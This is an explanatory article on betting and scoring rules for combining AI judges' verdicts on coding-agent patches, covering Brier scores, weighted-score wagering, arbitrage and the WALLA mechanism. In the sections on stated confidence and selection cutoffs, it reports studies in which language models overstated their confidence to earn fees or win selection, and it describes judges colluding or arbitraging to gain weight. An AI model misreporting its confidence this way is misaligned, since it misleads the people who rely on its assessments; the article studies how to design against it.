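# Betting mechanisms for combining AI judgements and paying for evidence about AI outputs

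## Why combine AI judges, and how a forecast can be scored

Betting mechanisms for AI judges are payment rules for a group of AI models that assess the same piece of work. Each model gives a probability that the work is good and stakes something on that estimate. When information about the work's quality arrives, the rule determines how much each model gains or loses. The stakes can also serve as weights for combining the models' judgements into one verdict. Economists and computer scientists first developed such rules for human forecasters. A newer, related mechanism, the evidence market, also pays participants for the evidence behind their beliefs.

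Suppose a coding agent, a language model that edits software with little supervision, delivers a patch for a reported bug. Three AI judges examine the patch and estimate the probability that it is correct as 0.9 (judge A), 0.6 (judge B) and 0.3 (judge C). The team that owns the software has to decide whether to merge the patch given these conflicting estimates.

### One judge or several

If the team asked only judge A before merging, it would risk merging broken patches, because even recent models accept many of them when reviewing alone. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models the same 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework. Every patch had passed the tests of the benchmark it came from, but stricter tests and a recheck of the labels classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers could read the code and run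 their own tests. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. If one incoming patch in six is wrong, roughly the rate in the Django benchmark data, this reviewer raises the share of correct patches among those it accepts from 83% to 91%. That improvement is useful, but the reviewer still accepts nearly half of the wrong patches. Its true performance may be somewhat better, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may never have asked for the behaviour that the failing test checks.

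A single verdict also depends on things unrelated to the work being judged. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger judges, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that AI code judges' scores depend strongly on the wording of the prompt.

If three judges get equal weight, which is the obvious remedy, a decisive observation by one of them counts for only a third of the result. Suppose judge C ran the patched program on an empty file and saw it crash, while A and B only read the code. Counting each forecast above 0.5 as a yes still accepts the patch by two votes to one, and averaging the forecasts still gives 0.6.

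Equal votes can do measurably worse than the best voter. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put nine models from seven model families to work on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with labels from 100 people per question. On one dataset the majority vote was right 77.7% of the time, against 84.2% for the best single model; on another the two were level. The main cause is that the models make the same mistakes on the same items. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

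*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges, which for Kohli's nine comes to 2.2. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the same formula to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Their errors on a standard set of preference questions had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4 judges. Majority voting took them from an average accuracy of 0.92 to 0.933. On a set of questions about safety it left them slightly below their own average.

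These results limit what any method of combining judges can achieve, including weighted methods. Kohli found that established reweighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters, even with access to the right answers. But those methods characterise each judge once for a whole dataset. Judge C's crash is specific to this patch, so a weight that uses it has to change from patch to patch.

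### Why not ask the judges how sure they are

Stated confidence does change from patch to patch and is easy to collect, but it is systematically biased. A preregistered study by Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometry and then had it try 87 of them. Its probabilities were far too high but still informative. In comparisons between a conjecture it resolved and one it did not, the resolved one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time. An aggregator could correct for this kind of inflation if the judges had no reason to change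 their reports in response.

AI judges have a reason to misreport their confidence once influence or money depends on the report. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) set up a game in which an AI agent earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task, whether or not it succeeds. They told a language model its true probability of success, so any overstatement could not be an honest mistake, and the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. On real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled from 0.096 to 0.192. The difference in average confidence between its right and wrong answers shrank from 0.285 to 0.139. This second effect probably does more harm, because a user can correct for a constant bias by subtracting it but cannot recover lost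 information about which answers are more likely to be right.

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) raise the same worry in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*. If an AI judge's weight depends on the confidence it reports, a company that sells the judge's services gains influence by having it overstate its confidence.

### Grading a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) introduces the subject with the most obvious rule, which gives a judge a score equal to the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. Suppose a judge believes the patch has a 0.7 chance of being correct, where "belief" means the probability it would state if its answer had no consequences for it. If it reports 0.7, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it reports 1, its expected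 score rises to 0.7, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

The quadratic score repairs this. It goes back to a 1950 paper by Brier, as the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) recounts, and usually bears his name. For a forecast *p* that the patch is correct, the Brier score is

- 1 − (1 − *p*)² if the patch is correct,
- 1 − *p*² if it is not.

The judge that believes 0.7 and says 0.7 now gets 0.91 in the good case and 0.51 in the bad one, so it expects 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. By saying 1 it would get 1 or 0, and expect 0.70. Nor does any other report do better than the truth. For a belief *q* and a report *p*, the expected score works out as

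1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *q* and otherwise worsens the judge's expected grade. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected grade, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. A rule that always gives a grade of zero is proper but not strictly proper, because every report ties.

Many papers drop the "1 −" and treat the squared error as a penalty, so lower is better. On that scale, a model that guesses on four-option questions and always states 25% confidence has an expected penalty of 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private questions. Five did worse than this guesser, and the best two scored 0.103. Developers can also use such scores to train a model to state its confidence, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025)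 does.

Several terms from economics describe payments based on scores. A participant is risk-neutral if it cares only about its expected payment, so it values a sure $10 the same as an even chance of $20 or nothing. A payment rule is incentive-compatible if a participant's expected payment is highest when it reports its true belief, and dominant-strategy incentive-compatible if this holds whatever the other participants do. The rule satisfies individual rationality, or voluntary participation, if every participant can join without expecting a loss. It is budget-balanced if gains and losses sum to zero, and weakly budget-balanced if the operator may keep a surplus but never adds money.

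A sponsor could pay each judge its Brier score in dollars. This rule is dominant-strategy incentive-compatible for risk-neutral judges, meaning that each expects to earn the most by reporting its true belief, whatever the others report. No judge can lose money by joining, because the score never falls below zero. The budget does not balance, since the sponsor pays judges A, B and C a total of $2.34 if the patch is correct and $1.74 if it is wrong. A risk-averse judge would shade its report towards 0.5, where it earns $0.75 whether the patch is correct or wrong. Whether a language model is risk-neutral depends on how its developers trained it, and the theorems assume that it is.

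### What a wager adds

The scores of the three judges, with the plain average for comparison, look like this:

| | Forecast | Score if correct | Score if wrong | Score the judge expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Judge B | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Judge C | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Plain average | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | |

The three judges' scores average 0.78 if the patch is correct and 0.58 if it is wrong, and the averaged forecast scores 0.06 higher in either case. Under the quadratic score, this gain always equals the variance of the forecasts, whatever the judges are like. But in each case one judge scores much higher than the averaged forecast, A if the patch is correct and C if it is wrong, and the team would like to know in advance which judge to rely on.

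Neither the scores nor the forecasts show which judges have evidence about this patch. Its scores arrive after the decision to merge, and past scores show who is good on average, which may have little to do with this one. Judge C may say 0.3 because it saw the program crash, or because seven in ten of this agent's patches fail and it never opened the file. The expected score in the last column is 0.79 in both cases, since it depends only on how far the belief lies from 0.5.

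The team cannot get round this by listening only to judges that report high confidence, even if it still pays everyone a Brier score, because a proper score guarantees honesty only when it is the whole payoff. Suppose the team listens to judges that report at least 0.7. If judge B believes 0.6, reporting 0.7 lowers its expected score by (0.1)², or 0.01, so it gains by exaggerating if being heard is worth more than that. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*: near a cutoff, a small exaggeration can win the whole prize, while the penalty grows only with the square of the exaggeration. In their experiment, six language-model agents competed for two places on the basis of their stated confidence. The agents raised their reports by 0.218 on average when only selection counted, and by 0.070 when a Brier score was added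 to the payoff. Even with the Brier score, about half of the agents that could cross the cutoff by exaggerating did so.

In a wagering mechanism, each judge reports a forecast and stakes an amount on it. Its gain or loss is the stake multiplied by a measure of how its score compares with the others' scores. In weighted-score wagering, the classical design, the comparison is with the average score, weighted by everyone's wagers. A judge therefore has reason to stake a lot only if it expects to outscore the rest. If judge C saw the crash, it should stake a lot. If it is only quoting the agent's failure rate, it should expect A and B, who at least read the code, to do better, and stake little or nothing.

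The aggregator then uses the wagers as weights. With stakes of 1, 1 and 3 for A, B and C, the combined forecast is (0.9 + 0.6 + 3 × 0.3) / 5 = 0.48, and the patch probably goes back to the agent. If C stakes only 0.2, the forecast is 0.71. This method assumes that the judge has a reason to avoid losses, either because a company behind it pays them or because its training rewards it for its winnings. Luo and colleagues use training, letting models learn from past payouts how much to wager. Wagers also don't correct a mistake that all three judges share, since none of them then has a reason to bet against the patch.

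### When the right answer comes, and when it does not

Scores and wagers both require someone to find out whether the patch was correct. Sometimes this happens routinely, as when the team runs a hidden set of tests overnight or the bug comes back within a week. The formulas above then apply unchanged, although whether a patch counts as correct still depends on the standard used. When Shen and colleagues rechecked the labels of their 90 patches against written rules, they changed 11, eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong.

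Perhaps more often, checking is possible but expensive. A senior engineer might review only one merged patch in fifty, so 49 out of 50 forecasts are never scored, and the payment rule has to create incentives using only the one that is.

No later event will settle some questions, such as which of two coding agents is better at the team's kind of work. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) takes as its main example the question of which of two models is better at a given task. Elections and sporting events resolve on a known date, but answering this question amounts to building a test set. The paper proposes paying traders to contribute the test questions and settling the bets by how the models do on them. The market builds on the logarithmic market scoring rule, under which each trader earns by improving on the previous forecast.

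## Betting in which judges share a common pot

When hidden tests decide the outcome for every patch overnight, judges can bet against one another without a sponsor. Each judge puts its stake into a common pot, and after the tests run, the operator divides the pot according to how well each forecast scored. The classical rule for dividing it is weighted-score wagering, which Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008) proposed in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*. It extends an older rule that required everyone to stake the same amount.

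### The payment rule

Let judge *i* stake *wᵢ* and earn the score *sᵢ*, and let *W* be the sum of all stakes. On top of getting its stake back, the judge gains or loses

*wᵢ* × (*sᵢ* − *s̄*), where *s̄* = (*w₁s₁* + … + *wₙsₙ*) / *W*.

The benchmark *s̄* is the stake-weighted average score. Any strictly proper score between 0 and 1 will do, and that range ensures that no judge loses more than it staked. With the Brier score and stakes of 3, 2 and 1 for judges A, B and C, the average is 0.86 if the patch is correct and 0.46 if it is wrong. The payments are:

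| | Forecast | Stake | If correct | If wrong | What the judge expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.9 | 3 | +0.39 | −0.81 | +0.27 |
| Judge B | 0.6 | 2 | −0.04 | +0.36 | +0.12 |
| Judge C | 0.3 | 1 | −0.35 | +0.45 | +0.21 |
| Sum | | 6 | 0 | 0 | |

The combined forecast is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3) / 6 = 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the plain average.

### Seven properties, and why other rules lack them

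Lambert and colleagues proved that the rule has seven properties. It balances the budget exactly, as the table shows. It is truthful, even though a judge's own score raises the benchmark that the rule subtracts. Judge A holds half the pot, so it keeps only half of any improvement in its score, but it still does best by maximising its expected score. The rule is also individually rational, because a judge that reports its belief expects to score at least as well as anyone who reports something else, and therefore at least as well as the average.

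The other four properties are less familiar:

- Anonymity: payments depend on forecasts and stakes, whoever submits them.
- Sybilproofness: a judge gains nothing by entering under several names. If A splits into three accounts that each stake 1 on 0.9, each account earns 0.13 when the patch is correct, which makes 0.39 again.
- Normality: if one judge changes its report and its expected payment rises, nobody else's expected payment rises with it. When A's expected score goes up by 0.10, A gains 0.15, B loses 0.10 and C loses 0.05.
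- Monotonicity: a judge that expects a profit expects a larger one from a larger stake, and a judge that expects a loss expects a larger loss.

Lambert and colleagues proved that every smooth payment rule that satisfies budget balance, anonymity, truthfulness, normality and sybilproofness is a weighted-score rule, except that the scoring formula may vary with the total amount staked. The formula cannot vary if the rule must also multiply all payments by the same number whenever all stakes are multiplied by that number.

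The proof derives the formula one property at a time. Truthfulness means that a judge maximises its expected payment by reporting its belief, and normality means that this report also minimises every other judge's expected payment, computed with the same belief. Near a maximum or minimum, a tiny change in the report has almost no effect on the expected payment. Lambert and colleagues use this to show that no payment can contain a term in which two judges' reports interact, so each payment must be a score for the judge's own report minus separate scores for the others' reports. When stakes are equal, anonymity requires the same scoring functions for every judge, and budget balance requires the other judges to lose, in equal shares, whatever a judge's score earns it. Sybilproofness extends the result to unequal stakes, because a judge that stakes 3 must earn what three judges with the same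 forecast and stakes of 1 would earn together. Stakes of 3, 2 and 1 can therefore be treated as six stakes of 1. Fractional stakes are divided into smaller equal units, and a continuity argument covers stakes that have no common unit.

The theorem implies that no rule with the five properties can pay a profit above 100% of the stake, and that on a yes-or-no question a judge that reports anything other than 0 or 1 always recovers part of its money. Judge A, for example, stakes 3 and can lose only 0.81. In *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*, Chen, Liu and Wang (2018) object that a stake that is never really at risk loses its meaning as a budget. They propose a lottery in which each judge receives tickets in proportion to what a rule such as this one would have paid it, and one ticket wins the whole pot. If the patch is correct, A would win all 6 with a probability of 3.39 / 6, or 57%. Expected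 payments stay the same, so a risk-neutral judge has the same reason to be honest, but risk aversion matters much more.

### Free money when the others disagree

Suppose three judges stake 1 each. One is certain the patch is correct and another is certain it is wrong, so one of them will score 1 and the other 0 whatever the tests show. If the third judge reports 0.5, it scores 0.75 either way. The average score is then 0.58, and the third judge earns the difference, about 0.17, without looking at the patch. A report that earns a profit whatever the outcome is called arbitrage.

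Chen, Devanur and colleagues (2014) worked out when such reports exist in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*. They start by rewriting the payment so that a judge's own score appears only once:

*wᵢ*(*W* − *wᵢ*) / *W* × (*sᵢ* − the stake-weighted average score of the others).

Under the Brier score, a judge that reports the stake-weighted average of the others' forecasts earns the factor in front times the variance of those forecasts, so it profits whenever the others disagree. Reports in a range around that average are also safe. With the two opposed judges, the third judge profits under both outcomes if its report is strictly between 0.29 and 0.71.

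Even when arbitrage is possible, a judge expects to earn the most by reporting truthfully. In the running example, B and C average 0.5, so judge A could report 0.5 and collect a sure 0.03, but A believes 0.9 and expects 0.27 from reporting that. Chen and colleagues add that the judges report simultaneously, so none of them knows where the safe range lies. That defence looks weaker for AI judges than for people, because if the same few models assess patch after patch, an outsider could learn roughly where their forecasts tend to fall. The outsider could then collect small profits and gain a share of the weight without contributing any information.

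A company that runs several of the judges can use the same trick. Chun and Shachter showed in 2011 that members of a group who disagree can earn more, whatever the outcome, by all submitting the same suitable forecast. Lambert and colleagues' claim that a group, too, maximises its total expected payment only by honest reporting therefore holds only if the members share one belief. If A and B both report 0.78, their stake-weighted average, their joint payment rises by about 0.02 whether the patch is correct or wrong, at C's expense. The combined forecast stays at 0.70, so the team might never notice, but it no longer learns what A and B each think.

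Chen and colleagues remove the arbitrage by changing the benchmark from the average of the other judges' scores to the score of those judges' average forecast. In the example with the two certain judges, the benchmark forecast is 0.5, which scores 0.75, so a third judge that reports 0.5 earns nothing. A judge can now profit under one outcome only by departing from the benchmark forecast and risking a loss under the other. With stakes of 3, 2 and 1, judges A, B and C receive +0.36, −0.13 and −0.37 if the patch is correct, and −0.84, +0.27 and +0.43 if it is wrong.

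These payments sum to −0.14 in both cases. The operator keeps the money that the judges used to gain from disagreeing, so the budget balances only weakly. The mechanism also loses normality, because a judge can expect to earn more when a rival's report improves. Chen and colleagues give the example of three judges with equal stakes who report 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The middle judge matches its benchmark and earns nothing. If the first judge moves to 0.4, which the middle judge considers exactly right, the benchmark shifts to 0.55 and the middle judge expects a profit.

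Chen and colleagues prove that arbitrage is possible under any rule that satisfies normality, changes payments continuously with the reports and never charges judges who all agree. An operator therefore has to choose between normality and preventing arbitrage. For AI judges that meet repeatedly, preventing arbitrage seems more valuable, because normality mainly guarantees that no judge profits from a rival's improvement. Mechanisms that give up normality to prevent arbitrage still keep truthfulness, voluntary participation and anonymity, and Chen and colleagues identify a large class of them that is also sybilproof.

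### Stake nothing or everything

The rewritten formula also shows how much a judge should stake. A judge's stake does not affect the average score of the others. It enters only through the factor *wᵢ*(*W* − *wᵢ*) / *W*, which always grows with the stake. If the other judges have staked 3 in total, the factor is 0.75 for a stake of 1, 1.5 for 3 and 2.73 for 30, and it approaches 3 as the stake increases further. A judge should therefore stake as much as the rules allow if it expects to beat the others, and nothing if it expects to do worse.

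Lambert and colleagues call this property monotonicity and consider it a virtue because it encourages large bets. It does no harm in their model, where each player fixes its stake before deciding on a forecast, for example because it has a set budget for the event. They support this assumption with evidence from horse racing, where bettors typically risk small amounts. But a team that uses the stakes as weights needs them to reflect the strength of each judge's evidence, and a judge that saw the program crash when it ran it would stake the same maximum as a judge with a faint hunch.

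All three judges in the example would bet the maximum. Each takes its own belief as given and thinks the others' forecasts are mistaken to some degree, so each expects to gain. If the maximum is the same for all, the weights are equal and the combined forecast is again the plain average of 0.60. The no-arbitrage mechanism has the same factor in front and the same problem. Luo and colleagues give this all-or-nothing betting as one of their two reasons for changing the payment formula; the other concerns beliefs.

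### When another judge's bet is evidence

A judge will stake nothing only if it thinks the others know something it does not. A judge that never opened the file should think so, even though it cannot predict which way the others' forecasts will lean. But the proofs of truthfulness and voluntary participation assume immutable beliefs, meaning that a judge would keep its opinion even after seeing the others' reports.

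The more obvious problem is that judges may refuse to take part. The three judges in the table expect gains of 0.27, 0.12 and 0.21, a total of 0.60, but the pot only redistributes its contents, so they cannot all be right. Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem, proved in 1982, shows that no one should accept a purely redistributive bet if the participants start from the same prior beliefs, update them by Bayes' rule and all know this about each other. This is because another participant's willingness to take the opposite side is a sign that one's own estimate may be wrong.

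The factor that multiplies the payment also weakens truthfulness, though less obviously. Suppose a judge stakes 1 and believes a patch is correct with probability 0.6. It knows that the others tend to stake 3 in total when a patch is correct and only 1 when it is wrong, so its factor is 0.75 if the patch is correct and 0.5 if it is wrong. Because a mistake loses more when the patch is correct, the judge does best by reporting 0.69 instead of 0.6. If the others stake 30 and 10, the best report is 0.61. According to Luo and colleagues, the bias generally shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of judges. A team with dozens of judges could ignore it, but panels of AI judges often have closer to three.

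Chen and colleagues defend the assumption that bettors never change their beliefs as closer to reality than the opposite extreme, since people on betting platforms do keep disagreeing. Their example is companies whose software bets within milliseconds on whether a web user will respond to an advertisement, with no time to study the other bids. Chen, Liu and Wang place real behaviour between the two extremes. They also report that Lambert and co-authors, in a 2015 journal version of their work, found that the rule still performs well for participants who update their beliefs, if they also get some enjoyment from trading. People at a racetrack may well meet that condition, but an AI judge meets it only if its developers give it a reason to bet beyond the expected winnings.

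### Wealth as a track record

So far the judges have bet once. If they bet on one patch after another and always stake everything they own, their past results determine their weights, and the all-or-nothing problem disappears because no one chooses a stake. Luo and colleagues analyse this arrangement for judges that report honestly. They use a scaled linear score, in which each judge's score is the probability it gave to what actually happened, divided by the probability that the combined forecast gave to it. If the judges' wealth sums to 1, weighted-score wagering then produces a simple update:

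new wealth = old wealth × (judge's probability for the actual outcome) / (combined probability for it).

Suppose two judges each hold half the wealth and give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 that a patch is correct, so the combined probability is 0.6. If the patch turns out to be correct, their wealth becomes 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 2/3 and 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 1/3. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers for the chance that each judge is the one with the right probabilities, starting from even odds. If they gave the next outcome probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, their shares move to 0.59 and 0.41. At any time, a judge's wealth is proportional to its starting wealth times the product of all the probabilities it has given to actual outcomes. Bayesian model averaging is the standard statistical method for weighting rival models by how well they have predicted the data. Luo and colleagues prove that the combined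 forecast equals this average, assuming that the average gives the true probabilities.

The method quickly identifies the best judge overall. A forecast's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome. If *M* judges start with equal wealth, the combined forecast's total penalty is at most ln *M* more than that of the best single judge. For three judges, this limit is 1.10, however many patches they assess.

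Luo and colleagues state their bound more strongly, against the best fixed mixture of judges, but their proof applies an inequality in the wrong direction and the stronger claim is false. Suppose two judges are good at different kinds of patch, and the two kinds alternate. On each patch, the better judge gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. A fixed equal mixture gives it 0.5 every time. The wealth-weighted forecast does worse because wealth reflects past accuracy, and the better judge changes with every patch. It gives the outcome 0.5 on the first patch, but the first judge then holds 90% of the wealth, so the forecast drops to 0.18 on the second. After two patches, its penalty exceeds that of the equal mixture by 1.02, more than the claimed limit of ln 2, or 0.69, and the gap grows by another 1.02 with every further pair.

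The scaled linear score also fails to keep the judges honest, since it rewards exaggeration just as the unscaled probability does. If a judge believes 0.7 and is too poor to move a combined forecast of 0.6, it expects its wealth to grow by about 4% when it reports 0.7 and by 17% when it reports 1. A risk-neutral judge will therefore report 1 whenever its belief is above the combined forecast and 0 whenever it is below. Such a judge loses everything the first time it is wrong, so a judge that maximised the expected logarithm of its wealth, instead of its expected wealth, would report its true belief.

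*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) restores truthfulness by using a proper score and staking only a small fraction of each judge's weight. Its rule, the Weighted-Score Update, multiplies each weight by 1 + η(*sᵢ* − *s̄*), where η is the fraction staked. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) notes that this resembles multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm, with each judge's loss measured relative to the group's. Since the payment rule is truthful, a judge that cares about its weight in the next round has no reason to misreport. The stakes are kept small for accuracy, because a wagering mechanism does not by itself guarantee that the group predicts about as well as its best member, as *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) points out.

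With a suitable η, Freeman and colleagues guarantee that over *T* rounds the group's total loss exceeds that of the best of *K* judges by at most 2√(*T* ln *K*). For three judges and 1,000 patches, this bound is 66, or 0.066 per patch on a scale from 0 to 1, with each judge staking 3.3% of its weight. Because the stakes are so small, the weights change slowly. If judges A, B and C each start with a third of the weight and the patch proves correct, A's share rises to 0.336, compared with 0.5 under the scaled linear score.

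Luo and colleagues present the difference between a fixed limit and one that grows with √*T* as a trade-off between accuracy and truthfulness. Part of the difference may come from the scoring rules covered, since their limit applies only to the logarithmic penalty, while Freeman and colleagues' limit applies to every proper score with values between 0 and 1.

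## Wagers that measure how much a judge expects to add

Luo and colleagues change the payment formula of weighted-score wagering to avoid its all-or-nothing stakes and its reliance on immutable beliefs. Their design, WALLA (advantage-aligned wagering mechanisms for LLM aggregation), charges judges for staking, so that a judge's best stake grows with the amount by which it expects to outscore the others.

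### The payment

On top of getting its stake back, judge *i* gains or loses

*wᵢ* × (*sᵢ* − *b₋ᵢ* − *c* *wᵢ*).

Here *wᵢ* is the judge's wager and *sᵢ* is the score of its forecast under any strictly proper rule. The leave-one-out baseline *b₋ᵢ* is a benchmark score that the operator computes from only the other judges' forecasts and wagers. The last term is the charge for staking, which comes to *c* *wᵢ*² in total, so doubling the wager quadruples the charge. The operator chooses the constant *c*. Luo and colleagues use *c* = 1/2 in their experiments, and the examples below use the same value, again with the Brier score.

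Suppose judge A stakes 0.18 on its forecast of 0.9. A's baseline is the average of B's and C's scores, with B's score counting double because B staked twice as much as C. This average happens to be 0.73 whether the patch is correct or wrong. A's own score is 0.99 if the patch is correct and 0.19 if it is wrong, and the charge is 0.09 per unit staked. A therefore gains 0.18 × (0.99 − 0.73 − 0.09) = 0.031 if the patch is correct, and loses 0.18 × (0.73 + 0.09 − 0.19) = 0.113 if it is wrong.

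A judge can lose more than its stake, unlike in the older design. If a judge stakes 0.6 on a forecast made with certainty and is wrong, while the others were certain and right, it loses 0.6 × (1 + 0.3) = 0.78. An operator that wants to be sure of collecting therefore needs a deposit larger than the stake.

### Why honesty pays, and how much to stake

A judge's expected payment is

*w* × (expected own score − expected baseline) − *c* *w*².

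The difference in brackets is the judge's score advantage, written *a* below. The judge's forecast affects its payoff only through its own score, because the baseline leaves that forecast out and the charge depends on the wager alone. For any positive wager, the judge therefore does best by maximising its expected score, which under a strictly proper rule it can do only by reporting its true belief. This holds whatever the other judges report, so honest forecasting is a dominant strategy.

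It also makes no assumption about how the judge formed its belief. Under WALLA, only the judge's own wager multiplies its score, and the judge knows its wager when it reports. The judge that believed 0.6 but did best by reporting 0.69 in the older design would therefore report 0.6. If it learns something from the other judges and changes its belief, its best report is the new belief.

The best wager follows from the same formula. Each extra unit staked adds *a* to the expected payment, while the extra charge for that unit is 2*cw* and rises with the amount already staked. The two are equal at

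*w* = *a* / (2*c*),

and a judge whose advantage is zero or negative should stake nothing. Judge A believes the patch has a 0.9 chance of being correct, so its score advantage is 0.9 × 0.26 − 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.18, and with *c* = 1/2 its best wager is also 0.18. It then expects a profit of *a*² / (4*c*), or 0.016. It would expect 0.013 from staking 0.10 and 0.009 from staking 0.30. At 0.36 the expected profit is gone, and beyond that A expects a loss.

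Dominance applies only to the forecast, because the best wager depends on how well the judge expects the others to do, and a judge can get that wrong. But the formula gives a best wager for any forecast, even a poor one. A language model can therefore keep its forecasts unchanged and learn only how much to stake, which is how Luo and colleagues train theirs.

The formula is undefined when nobody else stakes anything. Suppose only judge C ran the program, and A and B know this. A and B should both stake nothing, so C's baseline, an average of their forecasts weighted by their wagers, becomes zero divided by zero. The operator needs a fallback, such as the plain average of the two forecasts. But a judge that stakes nothing receives nothing whatever it reports, so A and B have no incentive to report honestly. A small compulsory stake would solve both problems, though judges with nothing to add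 should expect to lose slightly.

The gap also affects Luo and colleagues' proof that a stable set of wagers exists, meaning one that no judge wants to change. The proof uses a theorem that requires each judge's best wager to vary continuously with the others' wagers. When the others' wagers are near zero, the best wager can jump, because the baseline depends on their proportions however small they are.

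### Averaging the scores or scoring the average

The incentive to forecast honestly and the wager formula both hold for any baseline that excludes the judge being scored. Luo and colleagues work out two such baselines. WALLA I uses the average of the other judges' scores, weighted by their wagers. WALLA II averages the other judges' forecasts with the same weights, then scores the result.

The difference shows in the earlier case, where two judges stake the same amount and are certain of opposite outcomes. Under WALLA I, the third judge's baseline is 0.5, and a report of 0.5 scores 0.75 whatever the outcome. If the judge stakes 0.25, it earns 0.25 × (0.75 − 0.5 − 0.125) = 0.031 without looking at the patch. WALLA I still allows the older design's arbitrage, but the charge limits it to small stakes. In this case, the sure profit disappears at a stake of 0.5.

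Under WALLA II, the two opposed forecasts average to 0.5, and the baseline is that average's score, 0.75. The third judge now has no advantage and would only pay the charge. No report beats the baseline both when the patch is correct and when it is wrong. For example, a report of 0.7 scores 0.16 above the baseline if the patch is correct and 0.24 below it if the patch is wrong.

WALLA II gives up normality in exchange, as do the no-arbitrage rules of Chen and colleagues. In Luo and colleagues' counterexample, one judge believes the patch has a 0.5 probability of being correct. Of the other two judges, one is certain the patch is correct and has a stake of 1, and the other is certain it is wrong and has a stake of 2. Their stake-weighted average forecast is 1/3, so the first judge's expected advantage is (1/2 − 1/3)², or 0.028. If the judge that was certain of success changes its forecast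 to 0.5, which the first judge considers exactly right, the others' average drops to 1/6 and the first judge's advantage rises to 0.111. The rival's improvement therefore quadruples the first judge's best wager. Under WALLA I, the same change would reduce the first judge's advantage from 0.25 to 0.167.

A team that runs all its own judges might prefer WALLA I, where a judge's wager never rises because a rival improved. If outside companies supply the judges, WALLA II seems safer, because a judge that profits from arbitrage also gains weight in the combined forecast.

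### What the operator can lose

The older design balanced its budget by multiplying each judge's advantage by the share of the pot that the others had staked. WALLA drops this factor, so its payments need not sum to zero. For WALLA I, they sum to

(*w₁*²*d₁* + … + *wₙ*²*dₙ*) / *W* − *c* (*w₁*² + … + *wₙ*²),

where *dᵢ* is the amount by which judge *i* actually beat its baseline and *W* is the sum of the wagers. The first part is money the operator may have to add, and the second is its income from the charge. With scores between 0 and 1, no *dᵢ* exceeds 1. Once the wagers sum to more than 1/*c*, the charge therefore covers everything and the operator cannot lose.

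Below that level, Luo and colleagues prove that the loss never exceeds 1 / (4*c*), or 0.5 per question when *c* = 1/2, however many judges take part and whatever they stake. The loss reaches this limit when one judge stakes 1 and scores 1 while the others score 0 on negligible stakes. The same limit holds for WALLA II under the Brier score, because the average forecast scores at least as well as the average judge, and the higher baseline reduces every payment.

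A larger *c* reduces the possible loss and all the best wagers in the same proportion. The combined forecast doesn't change, because it depends only on the ratios of the wagers. But a larger *c* also reduces the judges' profits, and a company may not bother to examine patches for a tenth of the money.

The possible subsidy can give judges a reason to bet even when they take one another's knowledge into account, because an informed judge can earn money that no other judge loses.

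### From wagers to one forecast

Luo and colleagues consider two ways of combining the forecasts. Linear pooling is the wager-weighted average used so far, which gave 0.70 for judges A, B and C with stakes of 3, 2 and 1. Logarithmic pooling raises each forecast to the power of its judge's share of the wagers, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that the probabilities sum to 1. On a yes-or-no question, this is the same as taking a weighted average of the logarithms of the odds. The three judges' odds of success are 9, 1.5 and 0.43, and their weighted geometric mean is 2.98, or a probability of 0.75.

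Logarithmic pooling usually gives a more decisive forecast, but it is sensitive to probabilities near zero. If one judge with any positive stake reports exactly 0, the combined forecast is 0 however much the others have staked. An advantage is that when new evidence reaches every judge, updating their forecasts before pooling gives the same result as updating the pooled forecast.

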